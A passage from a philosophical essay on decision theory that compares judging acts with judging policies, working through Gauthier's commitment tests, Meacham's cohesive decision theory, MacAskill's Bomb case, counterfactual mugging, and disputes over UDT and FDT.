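Gauthier had earlier defended a more demanding test, under which it is rational to carry out a commitment if it was rational to make it given what one knew then. For people who have made commitments, this amounts to the policy target. The farmer's threat would have been worth making if its chance of success was above three quarters, because the average cost would then be below $2,000. In that case, under the earlier test, she should carry out the threat if it fails. Gauthier gave up this test because, once the threat has failed, the farmer knows that making it was not to her advantage, and carrying it out would mean disregarding that knowledge. Someone who keeps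 a promise to return help disregards no such knowledge, because she expected to be called on to return it.

As Parfit states the revised view, it is rational to act on a disposition if we have reason to believe that acquiring it made our lives go better. The man on the desert island who learned to ignore threats is about to die because of that disposition, so the view allows him to hand over the coconut.

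The later test gives a middle position between the two targets:

| Agent | Situation target | Later test | Policy target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller in town who promised to pay | refuse | pay | pay |
| Farmer whose threat has failed | repair the lane | repair the lane | abandon the lane, if the threat was worth the risk |
| Blackmail victim who resolved to refuse | pay | pay | refuse |
| Agent in Bomb who resolved to take the left box | pay $100 | pay $100 | take the left box |

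The third row uses the figures from Yudkowsky and Soares's case. The victim's resolution is about to cost him $1,000,000, and without it he would have lost only $1,000.

This position has a drawback, which Gauthier illustrates with a version of the harvest story where returning help turns out badly for the promiser one time in five. Without cooperation, the promiser gets 5 units and his neighbour gets 9. If she helps and he returns the help, she gets 10, and he gets 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. If he doesn't return it, she gets 0. Promising looks worthwhile to him because he can expect 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4, more than 5. But under the later test he would break his word in the unlucky case, where keeping it leaves him with 0. His neighbour can therefore expect only 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, less than 9, so she won't help and he gets 5. Under the earlier test he would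 have kept his word whatever happened, so she would have helped and he would have averaged 6.4.

Gauthier recovers some of this loss by letting people adopt general policies and apply the test to the policy as a whole. A firm that always retaliates against price-cutting may lose money on a particular occasion and still be better off than if it had never had the policy, in which case it should retaliate. The blackmail victim could argue likewise if he had scared off enough other blackmailers. Each one who leaves him alone saves him $1,000, so after 999 of them he has saved enough to make up for the demand that now costs him a million. With an error rate of 0.09%, he would scare off about 1,110 blackmailers for each one who threatened him, on average. Over enough such cases, the test and the policy target would tend to agree. They still disagree about a man who meets one blackmailer in his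 life, and about any threat that would bring complete disaster on the person who made it, because no earlier gains could make up for that.

### Acting as one would have bound oneself to act

Gauthier's test applies only to people who have committed themselves. A traveller who made no sincere promise, but whom the driver rescues by mistake, has no commitment to honour and may keep his $1,000. Someone who comes across two open boxes without having thought about them beforehand may likewise take both. Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory requires no earlier commitment. An agent who follows it does what she would have bound herself to do if she could have.

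Meacham developed the theory in response to *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003), which tells a story about Eve. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to her one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within a fixed time. She likes apple, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking the one in front of her, because a single piece never makes the difference between a finite number and an infinite one. So if her present choice doesn't influence her later ones, she should take every piece, and she loses Eden.

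*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) gives the pieces values of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and gives expulsion a value of −10. Taking them all is worth 1 − 10 = −9, while taking only the first million is worth almost 1. A plan to stop after a million doesn't help Eve if she is free to revise it, because the next piece will seem as worth taking as the earlier ones did. The story has no predictor, so good plans and good steps can conflict even when no one is predicting the agent's choices, though the conflict here depends on there being infinitely many choices.

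Arntzenius and colleagues judge each decision separately, and they think each of Eve's was correct. They write that agents like her suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self-bind".

Meacham thinks this excuse is too easy. To say that Eve would have been fine if she could have bound herself is to say that she would have been fine in a different situation, which doesn't make the theory's advice any better in this one. It is like defending CDT in the Damascus case by pointing out that the man would have a chance of surviving if he had a coin that Death couldn't predict. The excuse would work if no decision theory could save an agent who can't bind herself, but cohesive decision theory can. It ranks policies, which Meacham calls comprehensive strategies, by

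CoEU(s) = Σ P₀(w, given s) × U₀(w)

where w is a way the world might be, and P₀ and U₀ are the agent's initial probabilities and utilities. The agent then does whatever the best strategy prescribes for the problem in front of her. In Eve's case no strategy is best, since one more piece is always better, but the theory permits her to stop somewhere. Gauthier and McClennen go further, because if she planned to stop at a certain piece, their views require her to stop there.

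This rule is almost the same as UDT, which Dai had proposed a year earlier, but it connects the policy to the world differently. Dai's agent reasons about the output of its code, whereas Meacham's formula doesn't mention code. Its "given s" can be read causally or evidentially. The two readings give different answers about the exact copy, as CDT and EDT do, and they can also differ on Newcomb's closed box. Meacham points out that if the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born, a causal reasoner would take both boxes even if she could bind herself, since nothing she did could affect the forecast.

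Several people asked Meacham why anyone should act on her initial probabilities when she has better ones now. He replies that if they take "reasonable" to mean maximising expected utility by current probabilities, they are assuming that his theory is false. He thinks we should judge the theory by whether its recommendations seem right, and he admits that its record is mixed by that standard. Under the evidential form of the theory, an agent should leave $1,000 behind even when she can see the million. An alcoholic should go to a bar whose atmosphere she enjoys, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even though she believes she will probably drink once she is there. A sophisticated chooser would stay at home. Sophisticated choice is clearly better here, because the value of the alcoholic's plan depends on her carrying it out, and she probably won't.

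### Whether an earlier self has authority

Brian Hedden's *Time-slice rationality* defends the view that, when we assess whether someone is rational, two stages of her life stand in the same relation as stages of two different people's lives. On this view, what she ought to do depends on her state of mind now, so having once made a plan doesn't in itself give her a reason to finish it.

Hedden (2012) argues in *Consistency in Choice and Credence* that a person's options are only the decisions she can make at present. Nobody ever chooses a sequence of acts, so on this view a sequence can't be rational or irrational. Eve's choices together lead to disaster, but she could never choose them all at once. By the same reasoning, once the farmer's crops are in, he can choose whether to help his neighbour, but he can't choose the whole plan that ends with helping her.

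DiGiovanni uses this view against UDT in *Against dynamic consistency*. Before an agent sees the open boxes, she would like her later self to take only one, and she should force her later self to do so if she can. But merely intending it doesn't bind her later self, any more than endorsing a social norm obliges other people to follow it. DiGiovanni grants that people often carry out intentions they no longer feel like carrying out. For example, they usually go to the gym once they have worked up the will to go, and they usually keep secrets they promised to keep. But in those cases momentum or conscience gives the later self a reason of her own, and he doubts that anything similar would make the agent feel worse about taking both boxes.

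The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a traveller who would gladly rig up a bomb to blow off his own arm if he didn't pay, and asks why he shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni answers with a comparison. Suppose the traveller's mother, who values his survival as much as he does, meets him and the driver in town, and the driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. It would be strange to ask why she doesn't just burn the money. But the comparison leaves out the driver's prediction. The driver rescued the traveller because of what she expected him to do, and the mother's choice played no part. If the driver had rescued him only because she foresaw that his mother would burn the money, people who judge policies would say that the mother should burn it, and the same dispute would arise with two people in place of one.

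A resolute chooser could begin her reply with how people ordinarily use plans. Bratman (2017) observes that almost everything people do intentionally is part of a larger plan, which settles questions in advance and helps them coordinate their actions over time and with other people. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues against Hedden that at least one norm of rationality extends over time, namely to fill in the details of one's partial plans. Both points make it harder to treat one's past self as a different person, but they don't show that the farmer should return the help. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & Division of Deliberative Labor*, discusses the condition that a past decision gives someone a reason only if she can assume that she would reach the same conclusion if she reconsidered. Most everyday plans meet this condition, and relying on them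 saves her from deciding twice. The farmer's plan fails it if he considers only what helping will do for him from now on.

Even the pull people feel towards finishing what they started may have an explanation Hedden could accept. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of* traces it to a desire about the kind of story others can tell about us, a desire that social life has made inescapable. If the farmer has that desire, breaking his word would frustrate a desire he has now, and he can take this into account without deferring to his earlier self.

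The better reply is that the traveller applies Gauthier's later test in town, with everything he now knows, so he isn't obeying an earlier self. He sees that he is alive because he could make a sincere promise, and that even after paying he will be far better off than if he had never made one. Hedden can still object that this compares paying with a life that is no longer possible, when the traveller can now decide only whether to hand over $1,000. But the traveller himself gained from the plan, so he isn't sacrificing himself to a stranger's wishes.

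A victim who follows UDT and refuses to pay a blackmailer can't say this, because he knows his policy has left him worse off than he would have been without it.

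## Whether earlier odds still count once the situation is known

A blackmail victim who refuses to pay loses money or his reputation. In Bomb, a case MacAskill devised against FDT, an agent who follows the best policy may die. People who judge the act in its situation and those who judge the policy give him opposite advice, because they disagree about whether the odds from before he saw the bomb should still guide him.

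### Bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, a man must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left holds a live bomb, and if he takes it he will slowly burn to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated him to find out which box he would take. She would put a bomb in Left if she predicted he would take Right, and leave Left empty if she predicted he would take Left. She errs once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note explaining that she had predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The man has a happy life. He is the last person in the universe and nobody will predict his choices again, so he has no reputation to protect.

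Let ε be the error rate, 10⁻²⁴, and let D be the dollar value of what he would lose by dying. Judged before the forecast, the two policies cost him on average:

- take Left: ε × D
- take Right: about $100

Taking Left is the better policy if he values his life at less than $100/ε, or $10²⁶. If he values it at $10 million, the policy's expected cost is a thousandth of a trillionth of a cent. He could avoid this result by placing infinite value on his life, but then he could never justify the risk of crossing a street for pleasure.

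Once he sees the bomb, he loses D if he takes Left and $100 if he takes Right. He should take Right according to CDT, EDT and MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, but Left according to FDT and UDT.

### Flaws in the story

Wei Dai, commenting on MacAskill's essay, noticed that it doesn't specify what the simulated man sees. The answer determines which policy is best:

| Policy | Average cost if the simulated man sees Left empty | Average cost if he sees a bomb in Left |
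|---|---|---|
| Left, whatever he sees | ε × D | ε × D |
| Left if it is empty, Right if it holds a bomb | ε × $100 | about $100 |
| Right, whatever he sees | $100 | $100 |

If the simulated man sees that Left is empty, the forecast doesn't depend on what the real man would do in front of a bomb. The best policy is then to take Left when it is empty and Right when it isn't, so UDT agrees with MacAskill. Judging the act and judging the policy conflict only if the simulated man sees a bomb.

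Stuart Armstrong found a similar problem with the note. If the predictor wrote it after running the simulation, the simulated man never read it, so she predicted a choice made in a different situation. If she wrote it beforehand, she didn't yet know whether she would plant a bomb, so the real man can't learn from the note whether she did. He might also decide to do the opposite of whatever the note predicts. A reader of a later essay on Bomb worked out that, in that case, a predictor this accurate could leave him a truthful note at most once in a trillion trillion times.

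The story works if the predictor forecasts only what he would do on finding a bomb in Left, and plants one if and only if she expects him to take Right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (July 2026) states the case this way.

Even the repaired version is a poor test of intuition. Armstrong objects that setting a horrible death against $100 tempts readers to play safe out of fear. Even a slight doubt about the story would also justify playing safe. Suppose there is a chance u that the bomb is there whatever the man's policy is. Taking Left then costs at least u × D on average, where D is the value of his life. If D is $10 million, Left is a better policy than paying $100 only if u is below one in 100,000. Few people could be that sure of what they had been told about a dead predictor.

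Judging the act and judging the policy can still give different answers when nobody burns and the odds are believable. Suppose that Left holds a bill for $10,000 instead of a bomb, and the predictor errs once in a thousand times. The policy of taking Left costs $10 on average, and the policy of taking Right costs about $100. But someone who sees the bill loses $10,000 by taking Left and only $100 by taking Right.

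### Lost bets and unpaid debts

Demski compares the man who burns to a gambler who made a good bet and lost. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) repeats a similar comparison, in which someone mocks airline passengers for boarding a plane that later crashed, even though they chose well by the odds they had.

Critics answer that the man can see the bomb, so he is no longer choosing under uncertainty. They would accept his gambling on Left if he had to pick a box before anyone opened it, since people take far greater risks every day. As it is, he is more like a traveller at the gate who can see that the plane's engine is on fire and is still free to go home.

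A gambler who has lost but hasn't yet paid is a closer comparison for Demski's purpose. Suppose a bookmaker accepts bets on credit, but only from people he expects to pay if they lose. After the race, a loser could leave without paying and would gain nothing by paying. People who judge policies think he should pay, because he could get those odds only by being someone who would pay. Their critics can agree that the bet was good and still deny that this gives him a reason to pay now.

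Demski also argues that anyone who poses a decision problem should be able to specify how agents would reliably end up facing it. He calls this the problem's construction and judges agents by how well they do across the whole construction. For Bomb, it includes the predictor and her error rate. If a trillion trillion men whose policy is Left went through it, about one would burn and the others would pay nothing, while the same number whose policy is Right would pay $100 each.

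This requirement makes sense for comparing policies, because an average has to be taken over something. It is less clear why the man himself needs a construction, since nothing in it affects what will happen to him now if he takes either box. Anyone who insists that it is part of his problem is assuming that the earlier odds still matter.

Readers of *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* disagreed about whether the scene has to be real. One held that it only describes an input on which a predictor might evaluate the man, and that his own policy determines whether it ever happens. Another replied that whatever is happening to him is real. The first reader has a point if the predictor is perfect, because a man who would take Left then never sees a bomb. But MacAskill's predictor sometimes errs, and if she wrongly predicts that the man will take Right, he really will burn when he takes Left.

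### Being the simulation

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) gives the fullest version of the reply that the agent may be the simulation. It begins with a man who wakes in one of two identical white rooms. A coin toss decided which room, and a pill has made him forget what happened just before he fell asleep. He may take or leave a box that holds $10,000 if the coin came up heads and a $100 fine if it came up tails. Taking the box is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average. Asking whether he should take it if the coin came up tails is no use, because he can't tell how it landed.

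According to the essay, the man in Bomb is just as ignorant. The simulated man sees the same things he does, so he can't know that he is the real man. If he is the simulation, taking Left kills nobody and saves the real man $100.

One reader of the essay changed the story so that the predictor deduces the man's choice by analysing his brain, without simulating him. The man then has no reason to think he might be a simulation, but under FDT he should apparently still take Left. If so, the possibility that he is a simulation isn't the basic reason for taking Left under FDT.

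Even with a simulation, the reply is weaker than it looks. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) takes up the general question of whether a causal reasoner can arrive at the best policy by changing his beliefs about who or where he is. In Bomb, the answer depends on what the man expects himself to do. Suppose he cares about the real man as much as about himself, and a life is worth $10 million:

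- *He expects to take Right.* Both the simulated man and the real man will then see a bomb, so he thinks he is equally likely to be either. Taking Left would save $100 in one case and lose $10 million in the other, so he takes Right.
- *He expects to take Left.* A real man with that policy almost never sees a bomb, so he is almost certainly the simulation. Taking Left will almost certainly save $100, so he takes Left.

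Each expectation confirms itself, so the possibility of being a simulation allows a causal reasoner to take Left but doesn't require it. To prefer one pattern to the other, he has to compare them as policies, and his critics reject that step.

He must also care about the real man. As Dai points out, a selfish man should take Right, because his choice matters to him only if he is real, and then Left will kill him. UDT can't represent this man's values, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world, and a history doesn't mark which person in it is "me". Values that depend on such a mark are called indexical. Dai thinks there is no need to give an AI such values, but that people plausibly have them, which makes UDT harder to apply to people.

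Another commenter replied that even a selfish man would want to bind himself to Left before he opened his eyes. Dai answered that the man could say he had not bound himself, so taking Right was rational. Dai, who proposed UDT, conceded that he wasn't sure how to reply to that unless selfish values of this kind are somehow mistaken.

### Learning what one likes

MacAskill's other objection to earlier odds is easier to answer. Demski had told him that FDT is meant to maximize expected utility under the prior. MacAskill imagines a woman who expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, tastes both, and finds that she prefers hummus. He argues that avocado still has the higher expected utility under her prior, so a theory that uses the prior would require her to eat the sandwich she likes less.

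Demski replies that this leaves out her best policy. Suppose her prior gives a 70% chance that she prefers avocado, and that she gets 10 units of utility from the sandwich she prefers and 6 from the other. Before she tastes them, her policies are worth:

- always choose avocado: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8
- always choose hummus: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 = 7.2
- choose whichever she turns out to prefer: 10

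A policy can assign a different act to each thing the agent might learn, so an agent who judges policies by the prior can still act on what she learns. Under the best policy, for example, a woman who has found that she prefers hummus eats hummus.

In ordinary cases like this one, it also gives the same advice as updating. If what follows an observation x depends only on the act the agent takes after x, the value of a policy π is

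E[U | π] = Σ P(x) × V(x, π(x))

where V(x, a) is the expected utility of doing a after observing x. Each term contains one act, so the agent gets the highest total by choosing the best act for each observation separately. Someone who updates on x and then picks the best act does exactly that.

A predictor can link the terms. In the repaired version of Bomb, the chance of finding Left empty depends on what the man would do if he found a bomb there. He can't improve his act in front of the bomb without making the bomb more likely. Judging the act and judging the policy give different verdicts only when what an agent would do after one observation affects how likely another observation is, or what happens after that other observation. The sandwich eater faces no such link. MacDermott and colleagues add that, for an agent who has already conditioned on what she observed, it is hard to construct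 a reasonable problem in which choosing a rule instead of an act makes a difference.

### Counterfactual mugging

Most travellers who would pay the driver get home, and most agents who would leave the $1,000 behind find the million, so they can see that their policy has benefited them. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case in which nobody who is asked to pay has gained anything.

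Omega, a predictor who never lies, tells a man that it has tossed a fair coin and the coin came up tails. It asks him for $100. It adds that if the coin had come up heads, it would have given him $10,000, but only if it predicted that he would pay $100 on tails. He will never meet Omega again, and paying changes nothing else. The policy of refusing is worth $0, and the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

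Paying would still be the better policy with a biased coin if the chance of heads was above 100/10,100, or about 1%. If the man had known about the game beforehand, he could have agreed with someone to forfeit $1,000 for refusing Omega. But he learns of it only after the toss, when refusing saves him $100.

Of 1,000 people whose policy is to pay, about 500 receive $10,000 and about 500 lose $100 and get nothing in return. Under Gauthier's later test, a man asked to pay may therefore keep his money even if he had resolved to pay, because keeping the resolution would leave him worse off than if he had never made it. Under UDT, he should still pay.

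One reader of Nesov's post offered a more familiar version. A company is selling the last two tickets in a lottery, one of which will win $10,000. You aren't there, so your friend Bob buys one for you for $100. It loses, and Bob asks for his money back. Many people would pay him. Other readers pointed out that Bob is your friend and you want to encourage such favours. Bob also never made the prize conditional on your willingness to repay him. The case shows that people will sometimes pay for a good bet someone else made for them, but not that they would pay because of the odds alone.

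*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives an equivalent problem in which the other player needs only to reason well. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 0.5 each time, and she loses 25 cents. Her best policy therefore requires her to keep a low card hidden, though showing it would save her 25 cents. People follow the same kind of policy when they refuse to comment even on false rumours, so that their silence doesn't confirm the true ones.

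In a symmetric version of Nesov's case, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and pays $10,000 to anyone who would have paid if it had landed the other way. People who always pay end up $9,900 richer either way, while people who always refuse get nothing. The argument for paying is stronger here because people who always pay come out ahead in the actual world. That argument doesn't support paying in the original case, where someone who loses the toss and pays gets nothing back.

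### Which earlier odds

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the 0.5 in Nesov's calculation comes from. The answer hardly matters for a fair coin, because everyone gave it the same odds until it landed, but it matters more when the agent's opinion has changed over time.

Suppose Omega asks a man for $1,000 because the mayor won an election. If she had lost, Omega would have given him $1,000, provided he was someone who would pay if she won. The policy of paying is worth having if her chance of losing was above one half. In spring the man put that chance at 60%, but by the eve of the vote he put it at 30%. He should pay if the spring odds count and refuse if the later ones do. He held both sets of odds before he learned the result, so judging the policy rather than the act doesn't settle which to use.

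Demski's construction answers this for a textbook problem, where the author states the odds, but nobody states them outside a textbook. Meacham's cohesive decision theory uses the agent's initial probabilities, the earliest she had. But the earlier the probabilities, the less she knew and the more possibilities she took seriously. A reliable stranger could then charge her for losing bets on anything she was ever unsure about, including questions she settled in childhood.

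The odds also have to cover which predictors exist. Another reader of Nesov's post imagined No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose No-mega appears with probability p, and Omega appears otherwise and tosses its coin. The policies are worth:

- pay Omega if it asks: (1 − p) × $4,950
- refuse: p × $10,000

Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. Someone who updates would say that No-mega stops mattering once Omega has turned up, but someone who follows UDT keeps giving No-mega the weight it had before. So if p was 0.4, she should refuse to pay Omega even after it has turned up.

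Nesov replied that one should commit to paying only in exactly the situation he described, and others thought that predictors like No-mega were too unlikely to matter. Neither reply helps someone who follows UDT, because before she met Omega, she had no reason to expect Omega either. She should keep her $100 if the combined odds of meeting someone like No-mega were more than about half those of meeting Omega. Few people have any idea what that ratio is, so the advice to pay is much less secure than the $4,950 figure makes it seem.

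*Embedded Agency* notes that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. An idealised agent can do this because its prior already contains them all, but people regularly face situations they never considered. Under the commitment-theory proposal, the agent works out in each new situation what it would have been good to commit to. This lets the agent handle surprises, but it requires odds the agent never held, and someone has to decide what those odds would have been.

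### A coin that could not have landed otherwise

Nesov added a postscript in which the coin is deterministic, so it was always going to land tails and no one anywhere receives the $10,000. This doesn't change the calculation, since the agent didn't know how the coin would land. The commitment-theory proposal counts such cases against MacAskill's Global CDT. Under that theory, once the agent learns that the coin landed tails, he gives no weight to heads, even if he is evaluating a disposition rather than an act. He might have acquired the right disposition beforehand for situations he could have anticipated, but he had no warning of this one.

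The case becomes harder if a mathematical fact replaces the coin. Suppose Omega looks up the trillionth binary digit of π, asks for $100 if it is 0, and would have paid $10,000 if it were 1. Before anyone calculates the digit, a sensible person gives each value a chance of one half, and the policy of paying is worth $4,950. But the digit is 0 and could not have been anything else, so an agent whose prior included all of mathematics would have given 1 no chance. For that agent, the policy is worth −$100.

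So the answer depends on how much mathematics the prior leaves out. If paying for an ordinary coin makes sense because the agent once didn't know how it would land, the same reasoning seems to apply to the digit, which she didn't know either. But she can't set aside all her calculations, because she needs arithmetic to find out that paying is worth $4,950, and more of it to compare complicated policies. Her prior has to include the calculations that help her rank policies and leave out those that reveal she has lost, and nobody has found a principled way to separate them. Omega also has to work out what she would do if she found a 1 when the digit is 0, or a 0 when it is 1. Either result would be mathematically false, which brings back the problem of reasoning from impossibilities.

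### Later doubts and newer proposals

By 2023 Dai himself was "really not sure" that UDT "is even on the right track". He recalled that in its early days it seemed to solve several problems at once, including Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and cooperation between copies, but he now listed open problems that it had exposed. People seem to have indexical values, which UDT can't represent. There was no working account of how to set aside mathematical knowledge. People also can't read their own source code, so it is unclear how they should reason about what else depends on their choices.

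These doubts don't support the situation target. Dai has also called falling back on CDT unsatisfactory, because an agent who followed it and could rewrite herself would have an incentive to stop following it. He thinks UDT has shown that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised.

A newer approach, infra-Bayesianism, replaces the single prior with a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result across the set. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tested such agents on Newcomb's problem with a predictor who reads the agent's policy and is right between 50% and 100% of the time. With the payoffs used, one-boxing was better when the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, and two-boxing was better below that. The agents, which knew the payoffs in full,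 consistently chose the better policy in each case. This shows that they can take account of a predictor, but they observed nothing about the box before choosing, so the experiment doesn't test whether they would keep to the earlier odds after seeing a bomb.

An agent that holds a set of distributions still has to choose a prior. Dai told a researcher who works on the approach that he would find it unsatisfying if that choice were subjective. The researcher replied that it is, and that no prior does best in every world. If so, two people who both aim at the best policy and know the same facts about Omega could disagree about whether to hand over the $100 without either having made a mistake.

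## What it means for a decision theory to get the most utility

People who can't agree on which earlier odds to use might still hope to settle the matter by counting winnings. Defenders of FDT point out that people who follow it leave Newcomb's problem with a million dollars. Bentham's Bulldog points to Bomb, where people who follow CDT or EDT pay $100 and live, while people who follow FDT blow themselves up. Each side is right about its own example, so they must be counting winnings differently.

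### The argument from wealth

One-boxers ask two-boxers why, if they are so clever, they aren't rich. Lewis took the title of his 1981 paper from this question. When the second box is closed and the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000. Decision theory should help people get what they want, and two-boxers seem to get much less of it.

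Allan Gibbard and William Harper, in 1978, and Lewis, in his paper, replied that the predictor rewards irrationality. She gives a million dollars to people she expects to turn down a free $1,000. Such people will be rich, but that doesn't show that turning down the $1,000 was sensible. James Joyce defended CDT along similar lines in 1999. According to *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021), he argued that CDT makes the best of the agent's circumstances, given whether the money is in the box. On this view, a two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 should compare herself with a one-boxer who also found the box empty and left with nothing.

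The reply relies heavily on a comparison with the smoking lesion, the earlier example in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Brian Skyrms, 99% of people with the lesion get a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of people without it, whether or not they smoke. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. She can't tell whether she has the lesion. If she follows EDT, she doesn't smoke, because smoking would be a sign that she has it. She gives up $1,000 for nothing, since her choice doesn't affect the lesion.

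Gibbard and Harper thought one-boxing was the same mistake as refraining from smoking. In both problems, something the agent's act can't affect determines whether she gets the $1,000,000, and she then chooses whether to take a sure $1,000. They concluded that a rational agent must either take both boxes and smoke, or take one box and refrain.

Yudkowsky and Soares think an agent can consistently take one box and smoke. They ask what a CDT agent would do if offered two binding commitments: one to take a single box, which takes effect before the forecast, and one to give up smoking, which takes effect before the cancer spreads. She would accept the first and refuse the second, because only the first would make her better off. So the difference between the two problems matters even to her, but only before the forecast. Once the predictor has left, she can say that she has no more influence over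 the contents of the box than over the lesion.

Their criticism of the charge of irrationality is stronger. If a predictor rewarded people for following a theory that says to pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet, they would get rich, but nobody would take the theory seriously, because it does badly almost everywhere else. So "the problem rewards irrationality" is a good explanation of a theory's success when there is separate evidence that the theory is bad. The smoking lesion provides such evidence against EDT but not against FDT, whose followers smoke, so a critic who calls FDT's one-boxing irrational is assuming the conclusion. Critics can point to Bomb instead, but then their case rests on Guaranteed Payoffs, and the charge of irrationality adds nothing to it.

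Evidential reasoners have trouble using the argument from wealth against causal reasoners, because FDT agents can use it against them. When both boxes are open, evidential reasoners take both and average $11,000, while FDT agents average $990,010. If an FDT agent asked an evidential reasoner why he wasn't rich, the evidential reasoner would probably answer much as Gibbard and Harper did.

### Who comes out ahead

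In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill collects passages in which Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT gets the most utility, and finds that they mean several things by it. They sometimes compare the people who follow each theory, sometimes ask how much utility an agent would average if she faced the same problem repeatedly, and sometimes ask how she would fare in worlds other than her own. Which theory gets the most utility can depend on which of these comparisons is made.

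For example, in the smoking lesion problem, suppose that half of all people have the lesion, and that 80% of those with it smoke, compared with 20% of those without it. Then 80% of smokers have the lesion, so a smoker's chance of escaping cancer is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.206. A non-smoker's chance is 0.794. If someone decided at random who smoked, half of each group would have the lesion, and the chance of escaping cancer would be 0.5 in both.

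| Measure | Newcomb with open boxes | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Average over everyone who enters the problem | take one if full: $990,010; take both: $11,000 | refrain: $794,000; smoke: $207,000 |
| Average over those in the same situation | box full, take one: $1,000,000; take both: $1,001,000 | refrain: $794,000; smoke: $207,000 |
| Theory assigned at random before any forecast | FDT: $990,010; CDT and EDT: $11,000 | CDT and FDT: $501,000; EDT: $500,000 |

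FDT does best in both problems only in the last row. Refraining does better in the other rows, and in the middle row taking both open boxes also does better, which is the combination EDT recommends.

For the smoking lesion, the two figures in the middle row are the same as those above them because nobody can see whether they have the lesion, which puts everyone who enters the problem in the same situation. A causal reasoner can't justify smoking just by comparing people who know the same things. She has to compare people whose hidden circumstances are also the same, as Joyce does in Newcomb's problem. Smokers are $1,000 better off than nonsmokers both among people with the lesion and among people without it.

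Bentham's Bulldog uses the smoking lesion to argue that FDT doesn't get the most utility. He says EDT agents are less likely to smoke, so on average they will be healthier. They will be healthier only if the lesion also influences which theory people follow. If they took up EDT for an unrelated reason, such as a good philosophy teacher, half of them have the lesion, the same share as everyone else, and avoiding cigarettes has cost them $1,000 without improving their health.

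An argument about children involves a similar confusion. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would be strange to hide textbooks on the correct theory from her in case believing them made her do worse. MacAskill answers that it depends on the world she lives in. If she might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope that she follows EDT. If he knew that she didn't have it, he would hope that she follows CDT, and if people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope that she follows any other theory. But hoping that she follows a theory is different from choosing one for her. Learning that she doesn't smoke would be evidence that she lacks the gene, but teaching her EDT wouldn't change whether she has it.

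The last row of the table is about choosing a theory for a friend, so it measures the effects of assigning each theory. A causal reasoner can accept every figure in that row, just as they can build a machine that takes one box. The result also depends on when the friend receives the theory. If she receives it after the forecast, when the box is already full, CDT will earn her $1,000 more than FDT.

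Demski's measure, expected utility under the prior, is at least definite. But UDT tells the agent to maximise exactly that quantity, so UDT's success by this measure can't persuade anyone who doubts that the prior matters.

### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory gets the most utility in every problem. For example, a mind reader could give $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT and nothing to those who follow FDT. They therefore limit their claim to problems they call fair, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in the problem at hand. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor doesn't care why someone takes one box. They say they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

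Yudkowsky and Soares also admit they can't define fairness precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on behaviour, but the FDT agent always receives it, and a CDT agent may not. They think the right comparison is with a CDT agent who faces a copy of himself, but they don't know how to find the matching problem in general.

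MacAskill thinks a claim about an undefined class of problems is weak, especially when nobody has explained why the class is interesting. He adds that even in the standard examples, each side believes its own recommendation has the highest expected utility, because the two sides disagree about how to calculate expected utility.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that Newcomb's problem is unfair. He imagines a predictor who puts a million dollars in a box for anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He sees no important difference between this case and the original, since both make people's wealth depend on their views about a decision problem. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that his predictor rewards behaviour in a different problem, whereas Newcomb's rewards the choice the agent is now making.

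This reply is less convincing when both boxes are open. An agent who sees an empty box usually sees it because of what she would have done in front of a full one. If "the problem at hand" is her present situation, the predictor has penalised her for what she would do in a different situation, and the problem is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's own definition. If the problem includes the forecast and everything after it, it is fair. The appeal to fairness was meant to help decide whether to judge the act or the policy, but whether the problem is fair depends on that same choice.

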